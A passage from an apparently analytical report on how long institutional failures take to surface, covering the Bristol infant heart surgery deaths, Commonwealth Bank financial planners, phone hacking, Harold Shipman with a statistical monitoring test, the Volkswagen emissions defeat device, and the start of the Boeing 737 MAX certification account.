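In 1989 Bolsin took his concerns to the professor of anaesthesia, who advised him to keep records. On 7 August 1990 he wrote to John Roylance, soon to be chief executive of the trust that ran the hospital. He objected to a statement in the application for trust status and added that mortality among babies was "one of the highest in the country". Roylance telephoned him about the application. The Independent's *Bristol chief* reported that Roylance later told the inquiry he had thought the letter exaggerated.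 Bolsin recalled that James Wisheart, the senior cardiac surgeon, rebuked him for taking the matter to "outsiders", but Wisheart denied that they had met. In the BRI Inquiry's *Final Report*, the panel doubted that the letter was clear or strong enough to prompt an investigation. Bolsin had raised the deaths indirectly, which made it easy for Roylance to respond about the application instead.

Wisheart was also the trust's medical director, and Roylance relied on him for advice about the unit. When a worried parent wrote to the government in 1992, Wisheart drafted the hospital's reply, which said results were good. The health service had a procedure for reporting a doctor, known as the "Three Wise Men", but Wisheart had at one time held two of the three posts from which the hospital chose them. He seems to have believed his own explanation. In 1990 only five of 39 babies died, which the surgeons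 took as a sign of improvement, but 14 of 46 died the following year.

Bolsin and a colleague, Andrew Black, began tabulating the results for 233 children who had surgery in 1991 and 1992. Over the next two years Bolsin showed the data to a growing number of professors and consultants. Several urged him to share it with the surgeons, but he did not, partly because he thought they might cut off his access to the records. The panel understood why he avoided Wisheart, whom he may have feared, but regretted that he never approached the other surgeon, Janardan Dhasmana, who was more willing to admit his shortcomings. The data was broadly accurate but included four misclassified deaths among children with a hole between the lower chambers of the heart.

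The doctors had several chances to discuss the results openly but didn't take them. At a meeting in January 1994, an anaesthetist who questioned one of Wisheart's figures from rough notes was told his data "must be rubbish", and sat down. Bolsin presented nothing. That April a colleague arranged a dinner for Wisheart, Bolsin and Gianni Angelini, the professor of cardiac surgery, and asked whether anyone had concerns. Neither Bolsin nor Angelini raised any. Three days later Wisheart told the trust's board that the unit was getting excellent results with children.

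By then Bolsin had gone outside the hospital. In late 1993 he told a doctor at the Department of Health about his concerns, but two months later he wrote to her that further investigation would bring little benefit, since the trust had promised to improve. In July 1994, during a shared taxi ride, he gave another of the department's doctors, Peter Doyle, an envelope containing the data. Doyle filed it unread, which the panel called "a seriously inappropriate response". Doyle did write to Angelini for reassurance, and Roylance replied that the board knew of the problem, although nobody had told the board.

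The crisis came in January 1995, when Dhasmana was due to perform an arterial switch on Joshua Loveday, aged 18 months. The operation reconnects the two main arteries leaving the heart, and Dhasmana had already stopped performing it on newborns because of poor results. Angelini asked Wisheart to call it off. On 11 January nine clinicians met, and all agreed there was no clinical reason to stop, although Bolsin dissented on other grounds. Wisheart knew that Roylance was considering an independent review of the unit, but did not tell the meeting. The panel had little doubt that the others would have postponed the operation if they had known. Nobody told Joshua's parents about the meeting, and Joshua died the next day. Doyle then pressed for an outside review, which two visiting specialists carried out in February. The national media reported the story in April.

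The Health Secretary announced a public inquiry in June 1998, according to PSNet's *Learning from Bristol* (2015). Its panel, led by Ian Kennedy, reported in July 2001. For the years 1991 to 1995, all after Bolsin's letter to Roylance, the BRI Inquiry's *Final Report Summary* estimates that 30 to 35 more children under one died after open-heart surgery at Bristol than would have died at a typical English unit. These "excess deaths" are the number observed minus the number expected, so the estimate cannot identify which children would have lived. The panel's statisticians found that case mix did not explain the difference.

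The General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, disciplined Roylance and two others, according to The Independent's *Bristol heart inquiry*. Bolsin had already left for a job in Australia in February 1996. The BRI Inquiry's *Chronology of Key Events Relevant to and Including Expression of Concerns* records that his anaesthetic rota changed in April 1995, the month of the national publicity, and that he believed Roylance was threatening to dismiss him, which Roylance denied. The panel thought that Bolsin had not always acted most wisely, but that "he persisted and he was right to do so".

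### Commonwealth Bank's financial planners

Jeff Morris and two colleagues were much more direct than Bolsin, and went to a regulator with legal powers. They worked for Commonwealth Financial Planning, the investment advice arm of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The Parliament of Australia's *Commonwealth Financial Planning Limited* describes how one of the firm's advisers, Don Nguyen, moved cautious clients, most of them retired, into high-risk products. One couple in their mid-eighties lost half of their $5 million.

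The bank had reason to suspect Nguyen by 2006, when its compliance staff rated him a "critical risk". The regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), suspected problems across the whole business. After a year-long review, it told the bank in February 2008 that 38 representatives had this rating and only 12 of them had lost their authorisation to give advice. Those who earned more revenue seemed more likely to keep it. ASIC did not publish these findings and let the company run its own improvement programme. When Morris joined in March or April, a manager told him that ASIC had cleared the firm.

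The company suspended Nguyen in September 2008, but he came back on 15 October with a promotion. Morris and his colleagues concluded that managers wanted him there to talk clients out of seeking compensation, and on 30 October they faxed ASIC an anonymous report signed "the three ferrets". They warned that Nguyen and his assistants were cleaning up the client files, and that ASIC urgently needed to secure them. The bank later said that it had promoted Nguyen so that he would see fewer clients under closer supervision. The Senate committee called this explanation "nonsense". It had seen a note from November 2008 in which a compliance officer warned of a "huge compensation issue" if the company removed him.

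ASIC asked the company about Nguyen that December. The company answered that four clients had complained, that it had resolved three of the complaints, and that it was supervising him closely. ASIC accepted this and kept discussing him at meetings about the improvement programme, while telling the whistleblowers only that it was considering the matter. ASIC (2013) disputed that it had been inactive, since it was using regulatory tools short of a formal investigation. That is true, but it was checking an allegation of a cover-up by asking the firm accused of it. ASIC later told the committee that it had put "too much faith" in the company.

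In May 2009 the whistleblowers gave their information to the trade publication *Investor Daily*, which named Nguyen on 25 May. He was soon suspended again, and resigned in July. The bank then reported him to ASIC, and told the committee that the articles were one of several reasons for doing so. ASIC still took no enforcement action. On 24 February 2010 the whistleblowers gave up their anonymity and went to ASIC's office. A month later ASIC formally demanded documents from the company, allowing two weeks for the client files. The company delivered 79 files and could not find another 423, although 139 of those turned up in June. Morris suspected that staff had used the time to alter the files.

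Almost 17 months had passed since the fax, a delay that the Parliament of Australia's report calls "a significant failure". It is unclear what finally prompted ASIC to act. A law firm acting for Nguyen's clients began suing the company that same March, so the victims may deserve as much credit as the insiders. ASIC banned Nguyen for seven years in March 2011, and in October the company signed a court-enforceable agreement with ASIC.

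The regulator's own failure took longer to become public. Morris left the bank in 2013 and went public, and the Fairfax newspapers were the first to report ASIC's delay, according to Private Banker International. The reporters were Adele Ferguson and Chris Vedelago. Senators questioned ASIC about the case on 4 June 2013 and were dissatisfied with its answers, and the Senate ordered an inquiry within weeks, according to the Parliament of Australia. A year later the inquiry recommended a royal commission into the affair, and its chairman described ASIC as "lulled into complacency", according to Money Management's *Senate Committee recommends royal commission* (2014). The government declined, but in late 2017, after further banking scandals, it appointed the former judge Kenneth Hayne to lead a royal commission into the whole financial industry. Hayne delivered his final report in February 2019,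 more than ten years after the fax.

### How long each case took

| Interval | Bristol | Length | Commonwealth Financial Planning | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | Early 1988 to August 1990 | about 2½ years | March 2005 to 2006 | about 1 year |
| Time to tell | August 1990 to February 1992 | 18 months | 2006 to May 2009 | about 3 years |
| Time to accept | February 1992 to July 2001 | over 9 years | May 2009 to March 2011 | nearly 2 years |
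| Detection lag | Early 1988 to February 1992 | about 4 years | March 2005 to May 2009 | just over 4 years |

This report dates the Bristol failure from 1988 because the unit's earlier results were only slightly worse than the national average, and the panel saw no immediate reason for the surgeons to have acted on them. The public exposure is harder to date. *Private Eye*, a satirical magazine that also does investigative reporting, criticised the unit in six articles in 1992, starting on 14 February, and at least one parent read them and wrote to the government. By the definition used for the other cases, these articles made the failure public. But the surgery continued, and counting from the national coverage of April 1995 instead would give a time to tell of nearly five years and a detection lag of about seven. The earlier date also weakens the case for treating Bolsin as the discoverer.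 According to the chronology, he first met Phil Hammond, who wrote the articles, in April 1992, to check figures that Hammond already had from another source.

In the banking case, the earliest misconduct for which ASIC penalised one of the company's advisers dates from March 2005, and the 2006 rating is the first sign that the bank knew about Nguyen. The official finding is ASIC's ban on him. If the failure is the company's rather than one adviser's, the Senate report of June 2014 is a better end point, and the time to accept increases to five years.

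In both cases, insiders knew about the problem well before the public did, and public exposure did not resolve it. Earlier publicity would have helped the children at Bristol only if someone who could stop the operations had believed it.

### Protection from retaliation

Laws that protect whistleblowers usually forbid employers to punish them and let them sue employers who do. Australia introduced such a law for companies in 2004. It gave whistleblowers immunity from legal action over the disclosure and a right to seek reinstatement or compensation, and it banned revealing their identity. By 2009 only four people had used it to take information to ASIC, the corporate regulator.

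The law did not protect the three planners when they sent their fax, because it excluded anonymous reports. Morris said this had not made them hesitate. When they finally met ASIC, an official told them that they now had protection but that it "wouldn't be worth much". ASIC had no power to sue on their behalf, and Morris pointed out that a company determined to get rid of a whistleblower will always give another reason. Parliament widened the law in 2019 to cover anonymous reports and former employees, but a later parliamentary committee still found a confusing patchwork of statutes that left out the large professional services firms (chapter reproduced in barnoldlaw, 2024).

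Britain passed its Public Interest Disclosure Act in 1998, too late to help Bolsin. The Bristol panel thought the Act would not have protected him if he had gone public, because it covered only disclosures to employers, lawyers, ministers and certain officials. This reading seems too strict, since the Act also protects some wider disclosures by people who have already told their employer. But its effect on managers is doubtful. According to evidence given to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a more recent inquiry into events at a hospital in Chester, managers too often respond with "aggression towards the whistleblower".

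There is little evidence that protection alone brings more or earlier reports. ASIC received 845 reports in 2012–13 from people who might have qualified as whistleblowers, but without a count from before the law, it is impossible to tell how many would have reported anyway. Protection also doesn't help if nobody acts on the report. A Senate committee found in 2024 that ASIC takes no further action on most reports of alleged misconduct, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Senate report urges financial incentives to boost whistleblowing as ASIC review approaches*.

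### Confidential channels

A hotline or a designated officer lets employees report a problem without going through their own manager. The evidence for these channels is somewhat better. Frauds in the ACFE's survey were shorter at organisations with a formal reporting channel, and two academics told the Australian committee that employees report more in companies that support whistleblowing internally. Both are only correlations. In healthcare, the effectiveness of such arrangements "varies considerably", according to *Structures and practices of whistleblowing in healthcare* (2026).

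Some of that variation must depend on who receives the report. The "Three Wise Men" procedure was useless to an anaesthetist with doubts about a man who had supplied two of the three. American law addresses this problem by requiring listed companies to let employees report anonymously to the board of directors, bypassing the managers they may be accusing. An anonymous report would still have done little at the Commonwealth Bank if the board had passed it back to the planning business, as ASIC in effect did with the complaint it received.

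### Financial rewards

Rewards have the strongest evidence behind them. American employees exposed a much larger share of frauds in healthcare, where they can often claim part of the money recovered, than in other industries. The Australian committee agreed that rewards "do seem to improve rates of whistleblowing", though it relied mostly on witnesses' opinions. Greg Medcraft, ASIC's chairman, warned that Australian penalties were so low that a percentage of them might not tempt anyone. Morris suggested paying whistleblowers a share of victims' compensation. The bank had paid about $50 million by then, so 1% would have been $500,000. The 2024 Senate report also urged financial incentives.

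Paying whistleblowers a percentage of the money recovered works less well for safety failures. Nobody recovered a large sum from the Bristol surgeons for Bolsin to share, so a reward large enough to make up for losing a consultant's career would have had to be a fixed payment or come from a fine.

### False and self-interested reports

Governments have worried that these remedies would encourage spiteful or baseless claims. In 2004 an Australian parliamentary committee wanted the new law to cover anonymous reports and drop its requirement that whistleblowers act in good faith. The government refused both changes because it expected anonymity to encourage frivolous reports and feared that a disgruntled employee might start "an unnecessary investigation" at the company's expense.

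Brown replied that motives are hard to establish and often change, for example when an employer ignores a complaint or punishes the person who made it. A good-faith test also lets the accused attack the whistleblower's motives instead of the evidence. He argued that the law should require only that the information is true, or that the whistleblower had reasonable grounds to think so, since investigators know that a malicious tip can be as useful as any other. Rewards add greed as a motive, but a whistleblower paid a share of recovered money gets nothing if the claim fails, and the American study found no more frivolous lawsuits in healthcare than elsewhere.

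That is convincing about malice, but sincere people make mistakes too. Bolsin did misclassify deaths, and one of the professors he approached was right to question the figures. Marc de Leval, one of the two specialists who reviewed the unit in 1995, told the inquiry that with such data at his own hospital, Great Ormond Street in London, he would not have relied so much on the particular figures and would have started an open discussion.

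## Journalists, victims and independent testers

Stephen Bolsin could count deaths at Bristol because he worked in the operating theatre. People outside an organisation cannot watch its work like this, and unlike a regulator they cannot demand its files, so they get proof in other ways. Journalists persuade insiders to talk and collect internal documents that have become available outside the organisation, often through a lawsuit. Victims, or people who deal with many victims, may notice that separate cases look alike. Independent testers obtain a product and measure it themselves.

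### Phone hacking before 2009

In December 2005 the royal household complained to the Metropolitan Police that somebody seemed to be listening to voicemail left for aides to Prince William and Prince Harry. Details from the messages had been appearing in the *News of the World*, particularly in a column by its royal editor, Clive Goodman. The phone companies said they had not realised this was possible, according to the Leveson Inquiry's *Phone Hacking*. Detectives traced suspicious calls to Goodman's home, and in August 2006 they arrested him and Glenn Mulcaire, a private investigator who worked for the paper. They also seized Mulcaire's notes, which contained thousands of phone numbers and 91 voicemail PIN codes.

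The detective running the case had written in April that the practice was "probably quite widespread". But his officers belonged to the anti-terrorist branch, and in September its head decided to limit the case to two defendants because terrorism had to come first. Nobody searched the notes systematically for evidence against other journalists. Leveson thought the decision to limit the case was wholly justified. The detective later said another reason was that the press ought to regulate itself through the Press Complaints Commission.

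The Commission held its own inquiry in 2007, after both men had pleaded guilty. It questioned Colin Myler, who had become editor only weeks before and had been living in New York. It did not question Andy Coulson, the editor at the time of the hacking, on the ground that he had resigned and no longer answered to it. Myler blamed one journalist, and the Commission reported that it had no evidence to the contrary. Its chairman, Sir Christopher Meyer, later wrote in a letter that the report had been well received, "effectively killing the case as an issue in Westminster and Whitehall". The letter appears in the Leveson Inquiry's *The Press Complaints Commission and Its Effectiveness*.

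### The Guardian's story and its reception

A victim's lawsuit reopened the matter. Gordon Taylor, head of the professional footballers' union, sued the newspaper, and a court ordered the police to give him evidence from their files. In April 2008 his lawyers confronted the paper with an email from June 2005 in which a junior reporter had typed out messages from Taylor's voicemail. The email was marked "for Neville", which suggested that Clive Goodman was not the only culprit. The company paid Taylor to settle confidentially, and later settled with two more people from football on similar terms.

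On 8 July 2009 Nick Davies of *The Guardian* reported these settlements, which had cost more than £1 million, and described the evidence behind them. Sources who knew about the police inquiry told him that private investigators working for the company's staff had hacked thousands of phones.

Assistant Commissioner John Yates took charge of the police response the next morning and announced the result that afternoon. He did not wait for the 2006 files to come out of storage, and officers briefed him from memory. They told him there had been no evidence against other journalists, when the police had stopped looking because they lacked resources. He then told the press that prosecutors and counsel had "carefully examined all the evidence", which was untrue. Yates's basic mistake was to ask whether the article contained anything new. Davies had alleged that the police already held evidence against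 other journalists, which Yates could check only by reading the files.

Yates was also a friend of the newspaper's deputy editor. Leveson found no sign that this influenced him, but thought he should have passed the job to someone else. Later that month Keir Starmer, then the chief prosecutor for England and Wales, suggested a further look at the "for Neville" email. Yates told him it would "go nowhere", as Cooper reported from the inquiry in *DPP tells of police "pushback" on hacking investigation* (2012).

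The Commission opened a second inquiry and this time asked about the email. Myler replied that *The Guardian*'s allegations were "wholly false". The Commission could not compel Myler's newspaper to produce documents, and it did not request any. It weighed Davies's anonymous sources against the public statements of the police and sided with the police. In *PCC report on phone message tapping allegations published* (2009), the Commission announced that it had found no evidence that Myler's newspaper had materially misled it. The full report added that *The Guardian*'s stories "did not quite live up to the dramatic billing they were initially given". The Commission was thus relying on the police, who had left the press to the Commission in 2006. David Cameron told Leveson that he relied partly on the Commission's reports when he decided to employ Coulson.

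Seven newspaper editors sat on the Commission. According to Prospect, a High Court judge concluded in 2015 that one of them, Tina Weaver of the *Sunday Mirror*, had been involved in phone hacking.

The other papers gave Davies little help. The Leveson Inquiry called *The Guardian* "the sole newspaper which had taken this issue seriously", and Cathcart's *The Guardian and Press Reform* describes it as breaking from an industry party line. When the Commission's report came out, a columnist in *The Independent* mocked the "somewhat affronted air" with which Davies and his editor had given evidence to Parliament. Some of this was ordinary rivalry, but journalists elsewhere may also have had reasons to avoid the subject. One person *The New York Times* later interviewed said "every hack on every newspaper knew this was done".

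Libel law added to the risk. An English newspaper that accuses someone of a crime generally has to prove it if that person sues, and some of Davies's sources would not let him name them because they feared the company. But a successful libel claim came from Mark Lewis, Taylor's former solicitor, who was on Davies's side of the argument and sued after the Commission's report and a speech by its chair.

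### What kept the story alive

Davies kept checking what the police had said. Yates had promised in July 2009 to make sure victims knew about the hacking, so Davies asked the phone companies whether anyone had contacted their customers. Of the three main companies, only O2 had, on its own initiative. After he reported this in October 2010, the police found that nobody had told 58 of the 91 people whose PIN codes were in Mulcaire's notes.

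Parliament also helped. In February 2010 a committee of MPs called it "inconceivable" that nobody but Goodman had known. That September, *The New York Times* published an investigation based on court documents, police records and interviews with more than a dozen of the tabloid's reporters and editors. Sean Hoare, a former reporter, repeated his account on BBC radio.

The police again asked only for new evidence. *The New York Times* refused to hand over its material, and detectives interviewed Hoare as a potential suspect, so he said nothing. Detectives also wrote to 19 of the tabloid's staff through its lawyer, and nobody answered. On 10 December 2010 prosecutors concluded that the evidence fell "well below" the standard for a prosecution. The prosecutors were probably right about the evidence they had, but the police had still not searched Mulcaire's notes for more.

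Five days later *The Guardian* published details from a lawsuit by the actor Sienna Miller, whose lawyers had used a court order to obtain some of those notes. The notes suggested that the *News of the World* had commissioned the hacking as part of a wider scheme. Starmer had now learned from the press twice what was in the police's files, and in January 2011 he insisted on a review of everything. On 26 January the newspaper's owner, News International, gave the police three emails that it had found while preparing documents for the lawsuits. The same day, the police opened a new investigation, which the Leveson Inquiry describes in *A New Approach to the Allegations*.

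Public opinion turned only on 4 July 2011, when *The Guardian* reported that the *News of the World* had hacked the phone of Milly Dowler, a murdered schoolgirl. (*The Guardian* later corrected its claim that the tabloid's journalists had given her family false hope by deleting messages.) On 6 July the Commission withdrew its 2009 report. The *News of the World* closed within a week, and Yates resigned on 18 July. Most of the important facts about the hacking had been in print for two years, but the earlier victims had mostly been politicians, actors and people in sport. The public became angry enough for the government to order an inquiry only after learning that a murdered child's phone had been hacked.

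*Report into the culture, practices and ethics of the press* (Leveson, 2012) came out in November 2012. By then the company had agreed to pay damages on the basis that people there had lied to the police and destroyed evidence. Leveson left the question of who in the company had known what to a second part of his inquiry, which the government later cancelled.

*The Guardian*'s strongest documents came from police files, through victims who sued. If Taylor had settled before his lawyers obtained the email, Davies would have had little except anonymous sources, which the Commission had already shown were easy to dismiss.

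### Harold Shipman's patients

Harold Shipman was a family doctor in Todmorden and later in Hyde, near Manchester. He killed 215 of his patients between March 1975 and June 1998, according to the Shipman Inquiry's *Sixth Report*, and may have killed 45 more. His victims could not complain, and their families usually saw only one death each. People who dealt with many of the deaths were best placed to notice a pattern.

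Deborah Bambroffe, an undertaker, noticed that the dead were mostly elderly women, and that Shipman had often found them himself, at home, fully dressed and with no sign of illness. The doctors of the Brooke Practice, across the road from Shipman's surgery, learned of the same deaths through cremation forms. Before a cremation, a second doctor had to sign a form supporting the first doctor's account, and Shipman usually asked one of them.

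On 24 March 1998 one of these doctors, Linda Reynolds, reported her concerns to the coroner, the official who investigates unexplained deaths. She was a fellow doctor, but she had no authority over Shipman and could not see his patients' records. The Shipman Inquiry's *The Police Investigation of March 1998* (2003) sets out her evidence, which compared deaths among his patients with deaths at her own practice. In three months, 14 of her practice's 9,500 patients had died. Shipman, with about a third as many patients, had signed 16 cremation forms that she knew of, a figure that excluded burials and most hospital deaths. She told the coroner that he might be a devoted doctor who kept dying patients at home, or he might be killing them.

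The coroner called in the police, who gave the case to Detective Inspector David Smith. Smith never understood the comparison. He asked the register office for six months of Shipman's death certificates and received about 20 of the 31, but did not notice that this was too few to match what Reynolds had told him. He also did not check the national police computer, which would have shown Shipman's convictions for drug offences in the 1970s.

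Smith's medical adviser, Alan Banks of the local health authority, knew and respected Shipman. Banks examined 14 sets of records and did not find it strange that 13 of the patients were women. The inquiry thought he was unable to believe that a colleague might have harmed a patient.

A post-mortem examination was the best chance to settle the question. Reynolds had told Smith that two of the bodies were still with undertakers, but Smith did not raise this with the coroner. Tests on either body would have found morphine. The second body was cremated on 30 March, and Smith closed the investigation on 17 April. He told Reynolds that there was no apparent motive, although her concern had been the number of deaths.

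By then Bambroffe's father, Alan Massey, who trusted Shipman, had visited him and let him know that people were talking. The inquiry concluded that this probably made Shipman stop killing for a while and may have saved lives. He later killed three more patients, the last being Kathleen Grundy on 24 June.

Grundy's daughter, Angela Woodruff, went to the police in July because she believed somebody had forged her mother's will, which left everything to Shipman. Detectives had Grundy's body exhumed, found morphine, and arrested him on 7 September 1998. In January 2000 a jury convicted him of 15 murders. Reynolds's figures had pointed to many killings and Woodruff reported a single forgery, but the police knew how to investigate a forged will, which gave them a document to examine and an obvious motive.

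For more than three years, the Greater Manchester force accepted Smith's own account of his investigation and described the investigation as appropriate at the time. It did not concede serious flaws until 2002, on the first day of the inquiry's hearings on the subject.

### A statistical test for excess deaths

The statistician David Spiegelhalter and colleagues later examined whether routine death figures could have exposed Shipman before a neighbour became suspicious. They used a sequential probability ratio test, which checks the evidence each time new data arrive rather than after a fixed sample has been collected. According to University of Oxford lecture notes, this test needs the fewest observations on average of any test with equal or lower error rates.

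The test compares two explanations. Suppose that a doctor with similar patients would expect *E* deaths a year, and that the aim is to detect a doctor whose rate is *R* times as high. If deaths occur independently, the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of seeing *O* deaths is e^(−*E*) *E*^*O* / *O*! for the normal doctor and e^(−*RE*) (*RE*)^*O* / *O*! for the dangerous one. Dividing the second by the first and taking the natural logarithm gives the score for the year:

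*O* ln *R* − *E*(*R* − 1)

Each death raises the score by ln *R*, and each year lowers it by a fixed amount for the deaths expected anyway. The test raises an alarm when the running total passes a threshold. A common threshold is 4.6 (ln 100), at which the record is 100 times as likely under a raised death rate as under a normal one. A doctor whose patients die at the normal rate has at most about a 1% chance of ever reaching it.

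With 20 expected deaths a year and a test designed to detect a doubling, the scores are as follows.

| Deaths each year | Score added each year | Years to pass 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −6.14 | never |
| 30 | 0.79 | 6 |
| 35 | 4.26 | 2 |
| 40 | 7.73 | 1 |

A doctor with ten extra deaths a year could practise for almost six years before setting off the alarm, while one with 20 would do so in the first year.

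A doctor who started killing after twenty normal years would already have a score of about −123, which would take many years of murder to cancel out. Monitoring systems therefore usually use a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which stops the score from falling below zero. The 1% guarantee then no longer holds, because a doctor who starts again from zero each time has repeated chances to reach the threshold by bad luck.

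Spiegelhalter and colleagues found that the test would have flagged Shipman by about 1985, some 13 years before his arrest and while most of his victims were still alive. Reynolds's evidence would also have been enough to flag him. At her own practice's death rate, a patient list the size of Shipman's would have produced about 4.7 deaths in three months, so the 16 she knew about score 6.4. The full set of 31 certificates for six months scores 12.2. The 20 that the register office handed over score 4.5, just below the threshold, so a clerical error would have prevented the alarm. This calculation is rough, since one quarter at one neighbouring practice is a weak baseline, and Reynolds looked at the numbers because they already worried her.

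The test is difficult to apply to doctors whom nobody suspects. When researchers tried a related chart for the Shipman Inquiry on 1,009 of the about 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales, it flagged 11 besides Shipman. At that rate, a national system would have put roughly 300 other doctors under suspicion, many of whom might simply have cared for dying patients at home.

Guthrie and Love, of the University of Dundee, were even more pessimistic. They thought three years was the longest anyone could monitor a practice, because practices change so often. Within that time, a CUSUM chart had a better than even chance of catching a murderer only if there were ten extra deaths a year, and more than 15% of its results were false alarms. They concluded that monitoring was at best a "backstop" and that reforming death certification and the coroner system would do more good.

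Their objection is persuasive against using the test alone. The 1985 result came from statisticians who already knew which doctor to look at and had decades of his records. But flagging 300 doctors need not lead to 300 murder investigations. A discreet look at the circumstances of the deaths would clear most of the doctors, whereas the circumstances in Shipman's cases were very odd. Reynolds had both kinds of evidence, and the combination should have alarmed the police.

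### Volkswagen's emissions tests

Reynolds depended on forms that Shipman filled in himself. The engineers who caught Volkswagen had an easier time in this respect, because they could put their own instruments on the cars.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, knew that diesel cars in Europe emitted much more nitrogen oxide on the road than in the laboratory. It was not looking for cheating when it decided to test diesels sold in the United States. American limits were stricter, and the ICCT wanted to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible, according to Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the engineers. It approached West Virginia University in November 2012. The university proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

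In official tests, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds. The university's team instead used portable equipment in the cars to sample the exhaust on ordinary roads. They tested three cars in California in the spring of 2013 and drove one of them nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. Two of the cars were also tested on rollers at the laboratory of California's air regulator, according to the ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.*

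Thompson, Carder and colleagues published the results in May 2014 in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the American standard allowed, and the other 5 to 20 times as much, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The third car, a BMW, was at or below the standard on average. Traffic, hills and faulty equipment were therefore unlikely to explain the Volkswagens' emissions, since they should have affected the BMW too.

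The team had tested only three cars, and its measurements could not show why the Volkswagens polluted so much. It had presented its findings at a public meeting in San Diego that spring, with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in the audience, but much of the media missed them, according to CarAdvice's *How a university team revealed Volkswagen’s emissions testing defeat device in 2014*. Some of the same engineers had helped to expose similar cheating by makers of truck engines in 1998, so they must have had some idea that cheating was possible.

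Regulators had to press Volkswagen to admit the cause. The company blamed technical problems and announced a voluntary recall in December 2014, but when California tested repaired cars, the excess emissions remained. The regulators then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models without an explanation. On 3 September 2015 Volkswagen engineers admitted to the Californian regulator that the cars contained a "defeat device", software that recognised a laboratory test from signals such as steering and speed, ran the emission controls fully during the test, and turned them down on the road. On 18 September the EPA issued a notice of violation covering about 482,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2015.

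Europe had far more diesel cars and had seen the same kind of evidence earlier. A European Parliament committee of inquiry, which reported in 2017, found that European authorities had known for about a decade that emissions were higher on the road than in the laboratory, yet no national authority had discovered Volkswagen's software. Officials had mostly blamed the difference on an unrealistic test. So many cars exceeded the limits on the road that Volkswagen's did not stand out. Later testing confirmed that excess emissions were widespread among European diesels, according to the ICCT's *Reassessment of excess NOx from European diesel cars* (2023).

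Independent testing works wherever outsiders can obtain the product and test it in conditions the maker does not control. Outside researchers have found some failures of AI systems this way. Such testing would not have helped at National Women's Hospital, where the evidence was in patients' files.

### How much of each delay was silence

| Interval | *News of the World* | Shipman | Volkswagen |
|---|---|---|---|
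| Onset | 2002 or earlier | March 1975 | 2008 |
| Time to notice | none | about 23 years | none |
| Time to tell | at least 7 years | about 6 months | about 7 years |
| Time to accept | over 3 years | 16 months | none |
| Detection lag | at least 7 years | 23½ years | about 7 years |

These figures date public exposure to *The Guardian*'s story of July 2009, Shipman's arrest and the EPA's notice to Volkswagen. They date the official findings to Leveson's report, Shipman's conviction and the same EPA notice. One could instead date Volkswagen's exposure to the San Diego meeting, which would shorten the detection lag to about six years and lengthen the time to accept to more than a year. But few people outside the field heard about the results, and nobody at the meeting yet knew about the software.

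At the newspaper and the carmaker, as in most large frauds, several people knew from the start, so the whole delay was time to tell. Shipman worked alone and nobody else knew, so the table counts from early 1998, when the doctors across the road became suspicious. Almost all of his 23 years were time to notice, which a routine count of deaths might have shortened.

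## Regulators and certifying bodies

Regulators have legal powers that journalists and victims lack, but they tend to learn of failures late, partly because most of what they know about a product comes from the company that makes it. California's air regulator, for example, could refuse to approve Volkswagen's new diesels until the company explained itself, but it needed a university's measurements to discover the problem.

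Regulators also rarely have enough experts to check complicated products, so they let companies do some of the checking or accept certificates from laboratories that the companies pay. Where several offices share responsibility, each may hold only part of the evidence. An official who acts on a suspicion must immediately defend the cost to industry, whereas the harm from waiting may never happen. All these problems contributed to the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX and to the fire at Grenfell Tower in London.

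### Delegated certification at Boeing

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down, and the pilots could not regain control.

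The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which followed an 18-month investigation, gives the fullest account of how that happened. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and its tone is harsh. But it quotes Boeing's internal emails at length, and it shares many findings with a review that the FAA itself commissioned from several aviation authorities.

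In 2005 the FAA created a delegation programme under which a manufacturer chooses employees to check, on the FAA's behalf, that its designs meet the rules. These employees, then known as authorised representatives, were meant to handle familiar, low-risk parts of an aircraft so that the FAA's own engineers could examine anything new or critical to safety. Boeing still paid and managed its representatives, although they were supposed to serve the FAA in this role.

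In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before certification, Boeing was responsible for 79 of 91 tasks. The items the FAA first kept and later handed over included safety documents for the software involved in the crashes.

Staffing helps to explain this. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 employees, and Boeing had about 1,500 representatives. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers and six of those were senior, which is one senior engineer for every 250 representatives. Two technical staff covered each Boeing aircraft programme, and some of them had little experience.

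Delegation can be reasonable, and aviation authorities around the world use it. American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while the FAA was delegating heavily. The House committee thinks this record made Boeing and the FAA complacent.

The 2005 programme also made it harder for a worried engineer to reach the FAA. Individual designees had previously dealt with a contact at the agency. Engineers now went through Boeing's managers and advisers, which spared the FAA's experts many routine inquiries but also filtered what they heard. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that under the old one "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed.

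### What the FAA was told about the software

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The plane had two sensors that measured the angle at which the wings met the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one of them, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it.

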